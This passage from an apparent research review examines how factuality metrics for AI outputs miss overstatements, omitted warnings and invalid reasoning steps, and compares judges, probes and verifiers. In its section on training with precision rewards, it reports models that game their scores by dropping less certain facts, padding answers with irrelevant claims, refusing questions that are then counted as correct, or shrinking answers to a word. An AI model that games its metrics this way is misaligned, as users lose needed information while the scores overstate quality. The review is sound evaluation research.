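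If models apply the same standard when checking facts, they may accept a widened claim that a specialist would reject. The study did not test this, because the models had no evidence to check. When asked in the study how best to report a typical finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people.

### A severity scale that discounts overstatement

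Even when a checker notices an overstatement, the scoring rules may not count it. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite 51 research papers from short overviews and the original figures and tables. GPT-5.4 then compared each claim with the original paper and labelled it supported, neutral or contradictory.

Contradictory claims were also graded by severity. Major errors include wrong numbers, fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of methods, while minor ones include "overly strong generalizations" and imprecise wording. The published hallucination counts, 10.4 per paper for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and 3.0 for Codex with GPT-5.4, include only major errors.

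This rule would count "13% of users fell" as a hallucination about the Drug A study, because the correct figure is 12%. It might not count "Drug A prevents falls in all older adults". That claim might not even be a minor error, because the neutral category includes reasonable general statements that the original neither makes nor contradicts. An agent could therefore improve its score by replacing precise figures with sweeping claims.

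Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the major errors by hand and confirmed 96% of them, so the counted errors are mostly real. The check does not cover errors that the rule excludes.

### Are most overstatements harmless?

Grading overstatements as minor is partly justified, because many are harmless and people make them too. Wright and Augenstein cite research that found exaggerated claims in a third of health press releases and exaggerated advice in 40%. More than half of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used already contained a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such conclusions are necessary in science when the evidence justifies them.

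A strict checker would also flag sound claims. As Wang and Yu note, some researchers argue that rigorous observational studies can justify causal language. Hedges aren't always necessary either. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that hedges are nearly universal in most fields but less common in two journals, possibly because mathematical results can be certain. A model may also have been trained on other studies that confirm a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, DeepSeek often cited established knowledge to justify its broad readings.

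But human writers vary widely, and careful ones are a better standard than the average press release. The Journal Watch experts summarized research without significantly broadening its conclusions. Wang and Yu found that causal language was less common in higher-ranked journals and among more experienced authors. Someone who asks for a summary can also reasonably expect it to be as cautious as the source, whatever other writers do.

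The harm an overstatement does depends on what it changes. Replacing "was associated" with "is associated" is unlikely to affect anyone's treatment, but calling a drug safe after a 26-week trial might. In the audit of AI scribes described earlier, recording a plan as done was nearly always a critical error. None of the studies of exaggeration and certainty discussed here measured what readers did after reading an overstated claim, so the share of overstatements that are harmless is unknown.

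## Omissions

Unlike an overstated claim, an omitted fact doesn't appear in the text, so a checker has to get it from another source. Omissions made up most of the serious errors in several of the clinical studies described earlier, yet they barely change the usual factuality scores.

Factual precision counts only the facts an answer states, so an answer without errors scores 100% no matter how much it leaves out. When an answer does have errors, omitting a true fact lowers the score slightly, as the Drug A example showed, but omitting a warning lowers it no more than omitting a minor detail.

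Recall falls when an answer omits facts it should contain, but measuring recall requires a list of those facts. When a model summarizes a document, an evaluator can take the list from that document, but for an open question, the evaluator first has to find suitable sources.

### A target number instead of a list

F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE in 2024, avoids the list by setting a target number of facts, K. For an answer that states T facts, of which S are supported:

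precision P = S ÷ T

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Here are three accurate answers about Drug A, scored with K = 10:

| Answer | Supported facts | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight useful facts, including the bleeding risk | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| The same, with "Drug A is a drug" in place of the bleeding risk | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
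| The seven other useful facts and three trivial ones | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last answer omits the warning but still gets a perfect score, because F1@K depends on how many supported facts an answer contains, not which ones.

The score also depends heavily on K. An answer with 15 supported facts out of 20 scores 0.86 if K is 10 and 0.60 if K is 30. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in a set of model answers. Jafari and colleagues object that this makes the target depend on the models under evaluation, so if they all make few claims, the target is low and an incomplete answer can meet it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported facts instead. This avoids the arbitrary target but still doesn't show which facts are missing.

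### Removing the most important fact

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how scores respond when an answer loses its main point. GPT-4o answered each of 6,733 questions with a paragraph, then rewrote each paragraph in two ways, changing as little else as possible. One version left out the most important information, and the other got it wrong. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer begins by calling him a leader of the Apache. One altered version drops that sentence, and the other changes "Apache" to "Sioux".

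On open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, the average FActScore was 83.6% both for the original answers and for those with the key information missing, even though the shortened answers contained almost a third fewer facts (20 on average, compared with 29). Wrong key information lowered FActScore by about 5 to 7%, a small penalty for an answer that gets the main point wrong.

Wanner and colleagues propose measures that use only "vital" facts, those a reader must have for the question to be answered. For vital precision, a model picks out the vital facts in the answer. For vital recall, it draws up a list from source documents and checks which of them the answer contains. These are the results for questions with a single correct answer:

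| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers lacking at least one vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Restricting precision to vital facts makes it much more sensitive to wrong information but no more sensitive to missing information. When the key fact is missing, only recall falls, and recall of vital facts falls by almost half.

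Vital recall would be hard to use for flagging individual answers, as the last row shows. A rule that flagged any answer lacking a vital fact would catch 68% of the answers with the key fact removed, but would also flag 54% of the originals. Nobody had checked the originals, so some may have been incomplete. On open-ended questions the rule was almost useless, flagging 91% of the altered answers and 87% of the originals. Those questions had about ten vital facts each, compared with three for single-answer questions, and almost every answer lacked at least one. GPT-4o both removed the key information and decided which facts were vital, so the test may overstate how well the measures match a reader's idea of what matters.

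### Giving important facts more weight

The recall measure of Jafari and colleagues, introduced in the first section, grades importance instead of dividing facts into vital and other. Its reference facts come from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google searches for the general questions in LongFact, with duplicates merged. Each fact gets a rating from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and another for salience, or importance to the topic (s). With equal weight on both ratings:

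importance = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4

weighted recall = importance of the facts covered ÷ importance of all listed facts

Suppose the list for Drug A has four facts with invented ratings:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with kidney disease bled more often | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Users fell less often | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| The study lasted a year | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| It followed 400 people | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |

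The weights add up to 5.25. An answer that omits only the bleeding has a weighted recall of 3.25 ÷ 5.25, or 62%, while one that omits only the number of participants scores 86%. Without weights, both would score 75%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, of which GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were the strongest. They conclude that models have higher precision than recall, and that they cover a few highly important facts better than everything relevant. The first conclusion holds for biographies, where unweighted recall was between 3% and 11%, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Making more claims also didn't always improve recall much. On LongFact, Gemini made about eight claims for every fact on the list and had the highest recall (44%) but the lowest precision (29%). GPT-4o mini made five claims per fact and had nearly the same recall (43%)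 and the highest precision (39%).

The very low recall on biographies may be due as much to the list of facts as to the models. The prompt for extracting facts requests "something unusual about the topic" and discourages general statements, so the list may contain details that a good short biography would skip. Retrieval can also leave important facts off the list. If none of the retrieved pages mentions bleeding, an answer that omits it can still have perfect recall.

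### Judges that have the source in front of them

The source for a clinical note is the transcript of the consultation. The usual automatic check is a judge, a language model that reads both and reports problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested how well such judges detect omissions.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 a fact had been added or altered. Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes contain repetition. About a third of the facts appeared more than once, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed verification. They therefore also included omissions where a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

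The comparison covered eight judge designs, which differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. Each design's score was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its sound counterpart, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

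The designs did even worse when the judge saw one note without its twin, as it would in practice. The two that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones. Among the designs that gave a score, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones.

Changing the criterion, the answer format or the number of votes mostly changed how many notes the judges flagged, without making them much better at telling the two kinds apart. Rewording the prompt had a small effect. One judge, which the researchers' company uses in its product, was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line lowered detection from 16% to 13%, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 26%. The false-alarm rate was 12% in all three cases. Fox and colleagues also had a program rewrite the prompts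 and keep the versions that scored better, but the improvements disappeared on new consultations.

These results come mainly from one family of GPT models with reasoning turned off. Gemini judges showed the same gap, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But one Gemini design caught about 20% of single notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%, so a better model, or one with reasoning turned on, can make a plain judge somewhat useful.

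### Why missing text is hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the same weakness in a much simpler task. It removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, then gave models the original and shortened versions together and asked for the missing lines. A short conventional program could do this perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and GPT-4o had 42%.

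The models were much better at finding added text than missing text. When lines from the Harry Potter books were inserted into the poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick all found them with an F1 of about 99%. When lines were removed from the poems, they scored 74%, 30% and 33%, respectively.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. A model can attend to the tokens of an inserted line, but a removed line leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Average F1 rose from 67% to 83% for Claude, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where lines are missing and how many, which would help any reader.

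Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published run with the leading models of late 2026. The closest newer evidence is about images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) uses 452 photographs of ordinary objects with an essential part edited out, such as a wheelchair without its front wheels. Nine models released in 2026 correctly reported the part as not visible in only 40% to 70% of cases, although they were right about the unedited photographs at least 94% of the time. An analysis of one model suggested that the error arises when the model turns its internal state into an answer, which is a different explanation from a failure of attention. The cause is therefore still uncertain and may differ between text and images.

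### Listing the facts and checking each one

An evaluator can't put markers at the gaps in a clinical note, since knowing where they are would already solve the problem. Fox and colleagues instead turned the search for something missing into a series of checks for something present:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
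3. A judge decides for each fact whether it is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A simpler version without the severity grades scored 0.79 on omissions in consultations set aside for testing. The next table compares it, on the same 131 omissions, with judges that gave the whole note a single score.

| Judge | Flawed note scored below its twin |
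|---|---|
| One score for the note | 0.57 |
| One score, with the list of facts supplied | 0.63 |
| One score, with time to reason | 0.67 |
| One score, with both | 0.70 |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from requiring a verdict on every fact, and the list alone accounts for less than a third, although some of the single-score results come from only one run.

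Averaging those verdicts would lose much of their benefit. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average, so sound notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% from the same verdicts. A missing warning has little effect on F1@K for the same reason.

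One of the automatically rewritten prompts also contained the instruction to list the facts and check each one. It had done poorly at first because the judge had no room to carry out the instruction. With more time to reason, it became the best detector in the study, flagging any note that it scored below 10 out of 10. Suppose each method checks 1,000 notes, of which 100 have an omission:

| | Separate fact checks | Single rewritten prompt |
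|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 25 | 37 |
| Notes with an omission missed | 75 | 63 |
| Sound notes flagged | 24 | 56 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 40% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt finds 12 more omissions than the separate checks but also raises about 32 more false flags. Its flags take longer to review, because the doctor can't tell from a score below 10 what is missing, whereas the separate checks identify the missing fact. Both false-alarm rates are imprecise because they are based on 3 and 7 flags on 112 sound notes. Both methods did better on critical omissions, catching 40% and 59% of them.

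When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the separate checks caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught 4. These are the mildest omissions, but the surviving mention was usually under a different heading, where a doctor could miss it.

The thresholds also failed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The separate checks flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the notes without a verified finding. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. In the 1,000-note example, a 44% false-alarm rate would mean about 400 false flags. The true rate is probably lower, because some notes with real omissions may not have met the audit's strict standard for verification. With a stricter threshold set on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32% of the notes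 with a verified omission and 5% of those without a verified finding.

Fox and colleagues, who designed the separate-check system, work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. The system could have an unfair advantage on their benchmark, because both the system and the process they used to build the benchmark start by listing facts from a transcript. However, a cruder fact-listing method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the system every time. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which, but was one of the paper's authors. Fox and colleagues have released the benchmark and prompts, so others can repeat the test. With a Gemini judge, the system had only a small advantage, detecting 22% compared with 17% for a plain judge at the same false-alarm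 rate.

When the fact-listing system's verdicts were averaged into a coverage score, it scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, lower than any of the eight ordinary designs, because inventing a diagnosis doesn't remove any fact from the list. A developer who wants to catch both omissions and added or altered content needs a separate check for each.

### What training on precision does

A measure that ignores omissions does more damage when developers use it to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose an answer has T facts, S of which the evidence is expected to support. Dropping a fact with probability p of being supported changes the expected precision from

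S ÷ T to (S − p) ÷ (T − 1)

Leaving out a fact raises an answer's expected precision whenever that fact's probability of being supported is lower than the answer's expected precision. In an answer with ten facts and an expected precision of 90%, dropping a warning that is 80% likely to be supported raises the expected precision to 91%. Training on precision therefore rewards a model for omitting the facts it is less sure of, regardless of how much the reader needs them.

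Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used an even stricter reward. A long answer earned 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 points for giving little information. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when the reward covered only the final answer and not the model's reasoning:

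| Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.5 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| Biographies | 16.6 → 5.2 | 29% → 52% | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 90% → 96% | 20.3 → 10.8 |

The model lost over 40% of its correct claims on every test, along with the wrong ones (last column, calculated from the other two). Part of the drop on biographies came from the trained Qwen models refusing about 30% of those questions. The main accuracy measure counts a refusal as a correct answer. But training raised correct claims per biography from 4.8 to 6.1 when the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning.

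The penalty for thin answers was too weak. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, all the claims are supported in 49% of answers with 14 claims and 74% of answers with 6. Shortening an answer from 14 claims to 6 therefore gains about 0.25 points on average, while the penalty subtracts at most 0.2. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried three ways to stop the shortening and found that each had drawbacks.

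Chen and colleagues tried to prevent it with a reward made of three parts:

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights λ and μ and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

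| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the model trained on precision alone gave more facts than before, probably because the formula adds 1 to T. With no errors, an answer with one supported fact scores only 0.5, while one with 50 scores 0.98, so this "precision" already rewards length.

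*Only Say What You Know* describes a reward with added terms for detail and relevance, meant to prevent overly short answers. Rewarding detail led to padding. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Such an answer scores well on precision and detail but omits almost everything the user wanted. The relevance reward reduced the problem, but a judge that compares whole answers may miss the omission of a single warning.

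A later replication casts doubt on how well these methods work. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) repeated five of them, including Chen and colleagues', and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. With a tenth of the original training, Chen and colleagues' method raised precision slightly but reduced the number of supported facts per biography from 12.1 to 10.9 instead of increasing it. When the researchers trained all five methods on the same base model, 36% of the biographies from Chen and colleagues' method contained claims irrelevant to the question. Another method, FAITH, which was built for short questions, cut long answers to a single word.

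*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to rewarding recall. It prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and penalizes long or redundant answers. Unlike precision or a count of facts, a checklist can be used to reward a model for including a particular warning, but only if that warning is on the list.

### A good answer leaves things out

One objection to any measure of omissions is that writing well requires leaving things out. A patient who asks whether a drug is safe doesn't always need to know who funded the study. A model trained to maximize recall could bury an important warning among minor facts.

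The clinical results support the objection, since good notes routinely omit facts that are true and somewhat relevant. When Fox and colleagues widened their rule to flag missing facts that were moderately important as well as critical ones, detection rose from 25% to 59%, but the rule also flagged 36% of the sound notes. The cruder fact-listing method, which checked about 62 facts per consultation without grading their importance, flagged 99% of the sound notes.

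A measure of omissions therefore depends on a judgment of importance, and models don't make that judgment consistently unless someone defines importance for them. Two models that graded the same clinical details without guidance had a kappa of only 0.18. Two graders with a written rubric had a kappa of 0.66, though they were a different pair of models and graded a larger set of facts. A physician who reviewed ten facts that the system had rated critical under the rubric agreed with only one rating at first and with six after seeing more context, but considered all ten facts clinically important.

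Importance also depends on the reader. The higher bleeding rate among people with kidney disease is essential for an older patient deciding whether to take Drug A, but it can reasonably be left out of a one-line answer to someone who only asked how many people were in the study. An evaluator therefore has to decide who the reader is and what the answer is for before drawing up the list.

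## Invalid reasoning steps

Comparing a text with a list of facts can reveal an omission but not an invalid reasoning step, because a step can be valid or invalid whether or not its premises and conclusion are true. The table shows this with three arguments about US states. In reality, California has more people than Texas but a smaller area.

| Argument | Statements | Step |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so Texas has more people." | False premise, false conclusion | Valid |
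| "Texas is larger than California, so it has more people." | True premise, false conclusion | Invalid |
| "Texas is larger than Rhode Island, so it has more people." | True premise, true conclusion | Invalid |

A fact-checker would find errors in the first two arguments but accept the third, even though it makes the same mistake as the second.

Outside mathematics and logic, few conclusions follow with certainty. A large, careful trial that found no serious harm would be a good reason to call a drug safe, though not proof that it is. An evaluator has to decide how strong the support for a conclusion must be. In the Drug A answer, the support for "It is therefore safe" falls short of any reasonable standard.

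As shown earlier, atomic-fact scoring drops "therefore" and checks only whether the drug is safe. Keeping the connection might not help. Given the claim "Drug A is safe because its users fell less often", a verifier could find one page on the drug's safety and another on falls, then accept the claim without checking whether the falls data support the conclusion. To test the step, the verifier has to ignore outside evidence for the conclusion and judge whether the premises alone are enough to support it.

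### Thirty steps at 98%

Suppose an argument has 30 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. Each step has a 98% chance of being sound, independently of the others:

average step score = 98%

chance that all 30 steps are sound = 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

A measure that averages over steps would score these arguments at 98%, although 45% of them contain a bad step. For 95% of the arguments to have no bad steps, each step would have to be 99.8% reliable. False alarms add up in the same way, so a checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, again independently, would flag something in 45% of sound arguments.

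Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A thousand such arguments would contain about 600 bad steps. If the errors were independent, about 455 arguments would contain at least one. If the bad steps came in threes, only 200 arguments would contain any, and 80% would hold. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 312 papers and developers' reports and rates the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate as "limited or mixed", partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct errors as well as to make them. The 55% is therefore not an estimate of how often real arguments hold, but it shows how misleading an average over steps can be.

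### Separate verdicts on facts and logic

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people judge facts and logic separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 step-by-step answers by three now-obsolete models, including GPT-3. For each step that introduced a fact, annotators read up to three Wikipedia passages and decided whether they supported it. For each step that drew an inference, they decided whether it followed from the question and the earlier steps, assuming every stated fact was true. The first argument in the table above is adapted from their example of a valid step with a wrong premise.

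In REVEAL, 77.3% of the answers contained a factual step that the passages did not fully support, and 18.5% contained an invalid inference. The first figure overstates the number of false facts, since only 19 of the 40 unsupported steps that the researchers examined were false.

Automatic checkers were worse at judging logic than at judging facts. These are three of the results, as macro-F1:

| Checker | Is the fact supported? | Is the inference valid? |
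|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 85.9% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3 | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| T5 model trained to compare claims with evidence | 88.4% | 47.3% |

The T5 model was the best checker at judging facts and the worst at judging inferences. The prompted models tended to accept invalid steps. They judged whole answers better when they combined separate verdicts on the steps than when they gave a single overall verdict (76.4% compared with 61.9% for PaLM 2).

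People also find these judgments difficult. Agreement among REVEAL's annotators was 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on logic, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers set aside 18% of the answers because of disagreements. Two members of the survey team agreed more closely on 334 steps, with a kappa of 0.65 for unsupported premises and 0.73 for invalid inferences, but they worked in the same laboratory and received text already divided into steps.

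*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) presents a newer human-labelled dataset of reasoning by ten models over supplied texts. The labels include the kind of error in each step and an explanation. Steps could depart from the text even when the final answer was correct. When Pham and colleagues used verdicts on steps as a training signal, the answers became more accurate and the reasoning more reliable.

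Separate verdicts also show what to repair. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, made three more mistakes of the same kind, and multiplied the results to get 27, when the right answer is 3. The answer agrees with the working, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong, and the repair has to start from the first wrong remainder.

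In the second case, a model had to decide which of three statements were enough to identify a two-digit number. It correctly showed that statement I combined with either of the others gives 43. It then claimed that II and III together were also enough, although both say only that the first digit is one more than the second, which fits 32 as well as 43. No later step relied on this claim. Separately, the model chose an answer option that contradicted its correct results. Searching for more facts would not have fixed either error.

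### Finding the first wrong step

After one wrong step, it is unclear how to label the steps that follow. In the remainder example, multiplying the wrong remainders correctly is valid arithmetic but doesn't correct the answer. REVEAL leaves the logic of a step undefined if it follows an invalid one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels prefixes, each containing everything up to a given step. A prefix that contains an error is wrong, and so is every longer prefix, so the task becomes finding the first wrong step.

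*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses a third rule and marks every step derived from a mistake as wrong. If the first error in a 30-step proof is at step 10 and every later step depends on it, the proof has 21 wrong steps under this rule, but only one under a rule that counts just the first error. Scores per step are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different rules.

ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions labelled by experts, tests whether a model can find the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains the scoring, which combines two accuracies:

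a = share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step

b = share of sound solutions that the model accepts

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

On ProcessBench, a model that finds the first error in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones scores 72%. A model that accepts everything scores 0, so it gains nothing from the bias that REVEAL exposed. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ProcessBench's developers found that several process reward models, which are trained to score reasoning steps, generalized poorly to harder problems.

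Hard2Verify covers harder material, with 200 proofs that frontier models wrote for 80 competition problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses it to test a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can settle whether a step is valid once someone has translated the argument into a formal language. Yu and colleagues warn that translation programs can silently repair a faulty statement, so that the proof is no longer of the statement the model wrote.

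Outside mathematics, *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 records of AI agents that planned, searched and used tools to complete a task, in 7.6 steps on average. The final answer was wrong in 443 of them. Human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer, and 13 models then tried to find that step. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded.

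| Kind of error in the responsible step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as a false assumption or an unsuitable subgoal | 25.4% | 31.3% |
| Retrieval, such as a poor search or a misleading summary | 45.1% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning, including calculation | 64.4% | 57.6% |
| Wrong information from the user | 50.7% | 39.7% |
| Tool use, such as a missing or incorrect call | 14.6% | 4.9% |
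| **All** | **41.1%** | **32.7%** |

Random guessing found the responsible step 8.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result with the standard prompt. GPT-5 improved to 42.7% when it received the record one step at a time, but this took more than three times as many tokens. Longer records were harder, and with the standard prompt GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of records with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

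These scores are low partly by design, because the researchers removed every record on which four models agreed. The annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Both models located reasoning errors most easily, but that category includes miscalculations as well as invalid inferences. A more serious limitation is that a record counts as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong, so an agent that reached the right answer through a bad step, as in the Rhode Island argument, would count as sound.

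### Checking each step before the next

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a separate verifier to correct a model's reasoning while the model is still writing it. (This SAFE is unrelated to the 2024 fact-checking system of the same name.) The model answers multi-hop questions, which require it to combine facts from several passages. It writes one small step at a time, and the verifier compares each step with the passages and the earlier steps. If the verifier finds an error, it returns the type of error, an explanation and a suggested correction, and the model tries again.

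| Category | What the verifier looks for |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Repetition, irrelevant steps, or continuing after reaching the answer |
| Attribution | A fact that the passages contradict or don't support, or a skipped link |
| Logical | A relation that does not follow from the earlier steps |
| Final answer | A conclusion that the reasoning does not reach |

In one example, a model had to identify which of two films had the director who died earlier. Without the verifier, it looked up both directors' death dates and compared them correctly, but never established who had directed which film. It answered with a director's name, Chester Withey, instead of a film. When the verifier required the link between films and directors at the first step, the model gave the right film.

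On three sets of questions, five small models averaged 76.7% accuracy without verification and 85.6% when a separate verifier checked their steps. When the models checked their own steps, average accuracy fell to 75.2%, and four of the five did worse than with no checking. Stronger models gained less from the separate verifier. On 300 questions each, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 86.7% to 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0%. Before testing, Kwon and colleagues removed questions for which their software could not trace a supported path to the answer, so all the test questions suited the method.

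Procedural errors made up 64.1% of the errors the verifier detected. These include repeating a true statement, which is wasteful but doesn't make the reasoning invalid, so the figure doesn't show that most of the bad steps were invalid. Removing logical errors from the verifier's training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, while removing attribution errors lowered it by 1.8 to 2.6 points. The main measure is the accuracy of the final answer, so the results don't show what share of invalid inferences the verifier catches.

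### Probes that follow the reasoning

Probes like those described earlier can monitor reasoning with less computation than a separate verifier. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two probes for each of three small models in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treating each sentence as a step. One probe estimates whether the current step introduces something incorrect or unsupported, and the other estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. The second estimate can return to "sound" if the model corrects itself, unlike the prefix labels in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

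| Model | Steps labelled as hallucinated | AUC, single steps | AUC, whole reasoning at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 14% | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For two of the models, the probes were better at judging single steps than at judging the reasoning as a whole. They also became less reliable as the reasoning went on. On Llama, the AUC for single steps fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last. Lu and colleagues suggest that new errors are harder to distinguish once a lot of earlier text has built up in the model's internal state.

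Claude 4.5 supplied the labels, and people reviewed a sample. The labels don't distinguish a false fact from an invalid inference, so a probe that detected only false facts could still have a good AUC.

The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues also predicted wrong answers to MATH problems, but that did not show that they could locate a bad step. A probe that only detected difficult problems could do well on that test, because models get more of those wrong. To find out, researchers would need to check whether a probe's score rises at the first wrong step in solutions with labelled steps.

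### False facts on the way to an answer

A reasoning model often recalls related facts before it answers, even when the question needs no inference. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some of those facts are false. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each of 2,000 factual questions 100 times. They extracted the facts from its written reasoning, and a second copy of the model checked each one with web search.

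| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct when every checked fact was true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Answers correct when at least one was false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the share of correct answers after reasoning with a false fact against the share after reasoning without one, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference, and the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. If the first line passes through the origin, a model that answers a question correctly half the time after reasoning without a false fact would do so about 42% of the time after reasoning with one. The effect remains, but it is much smaller than the gap in the raw percentages.

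Yu and colleagues point out that nobody inserted the false facts deliberately, so something else about an attempt, such as the model's confidence, could explain both the false fact and the wrong answer. More than a quarter of the SimpleQA-Verified attempts with a false fact still ended in a correct answer, so checking only the answer would miss many false statements in the reasoning.

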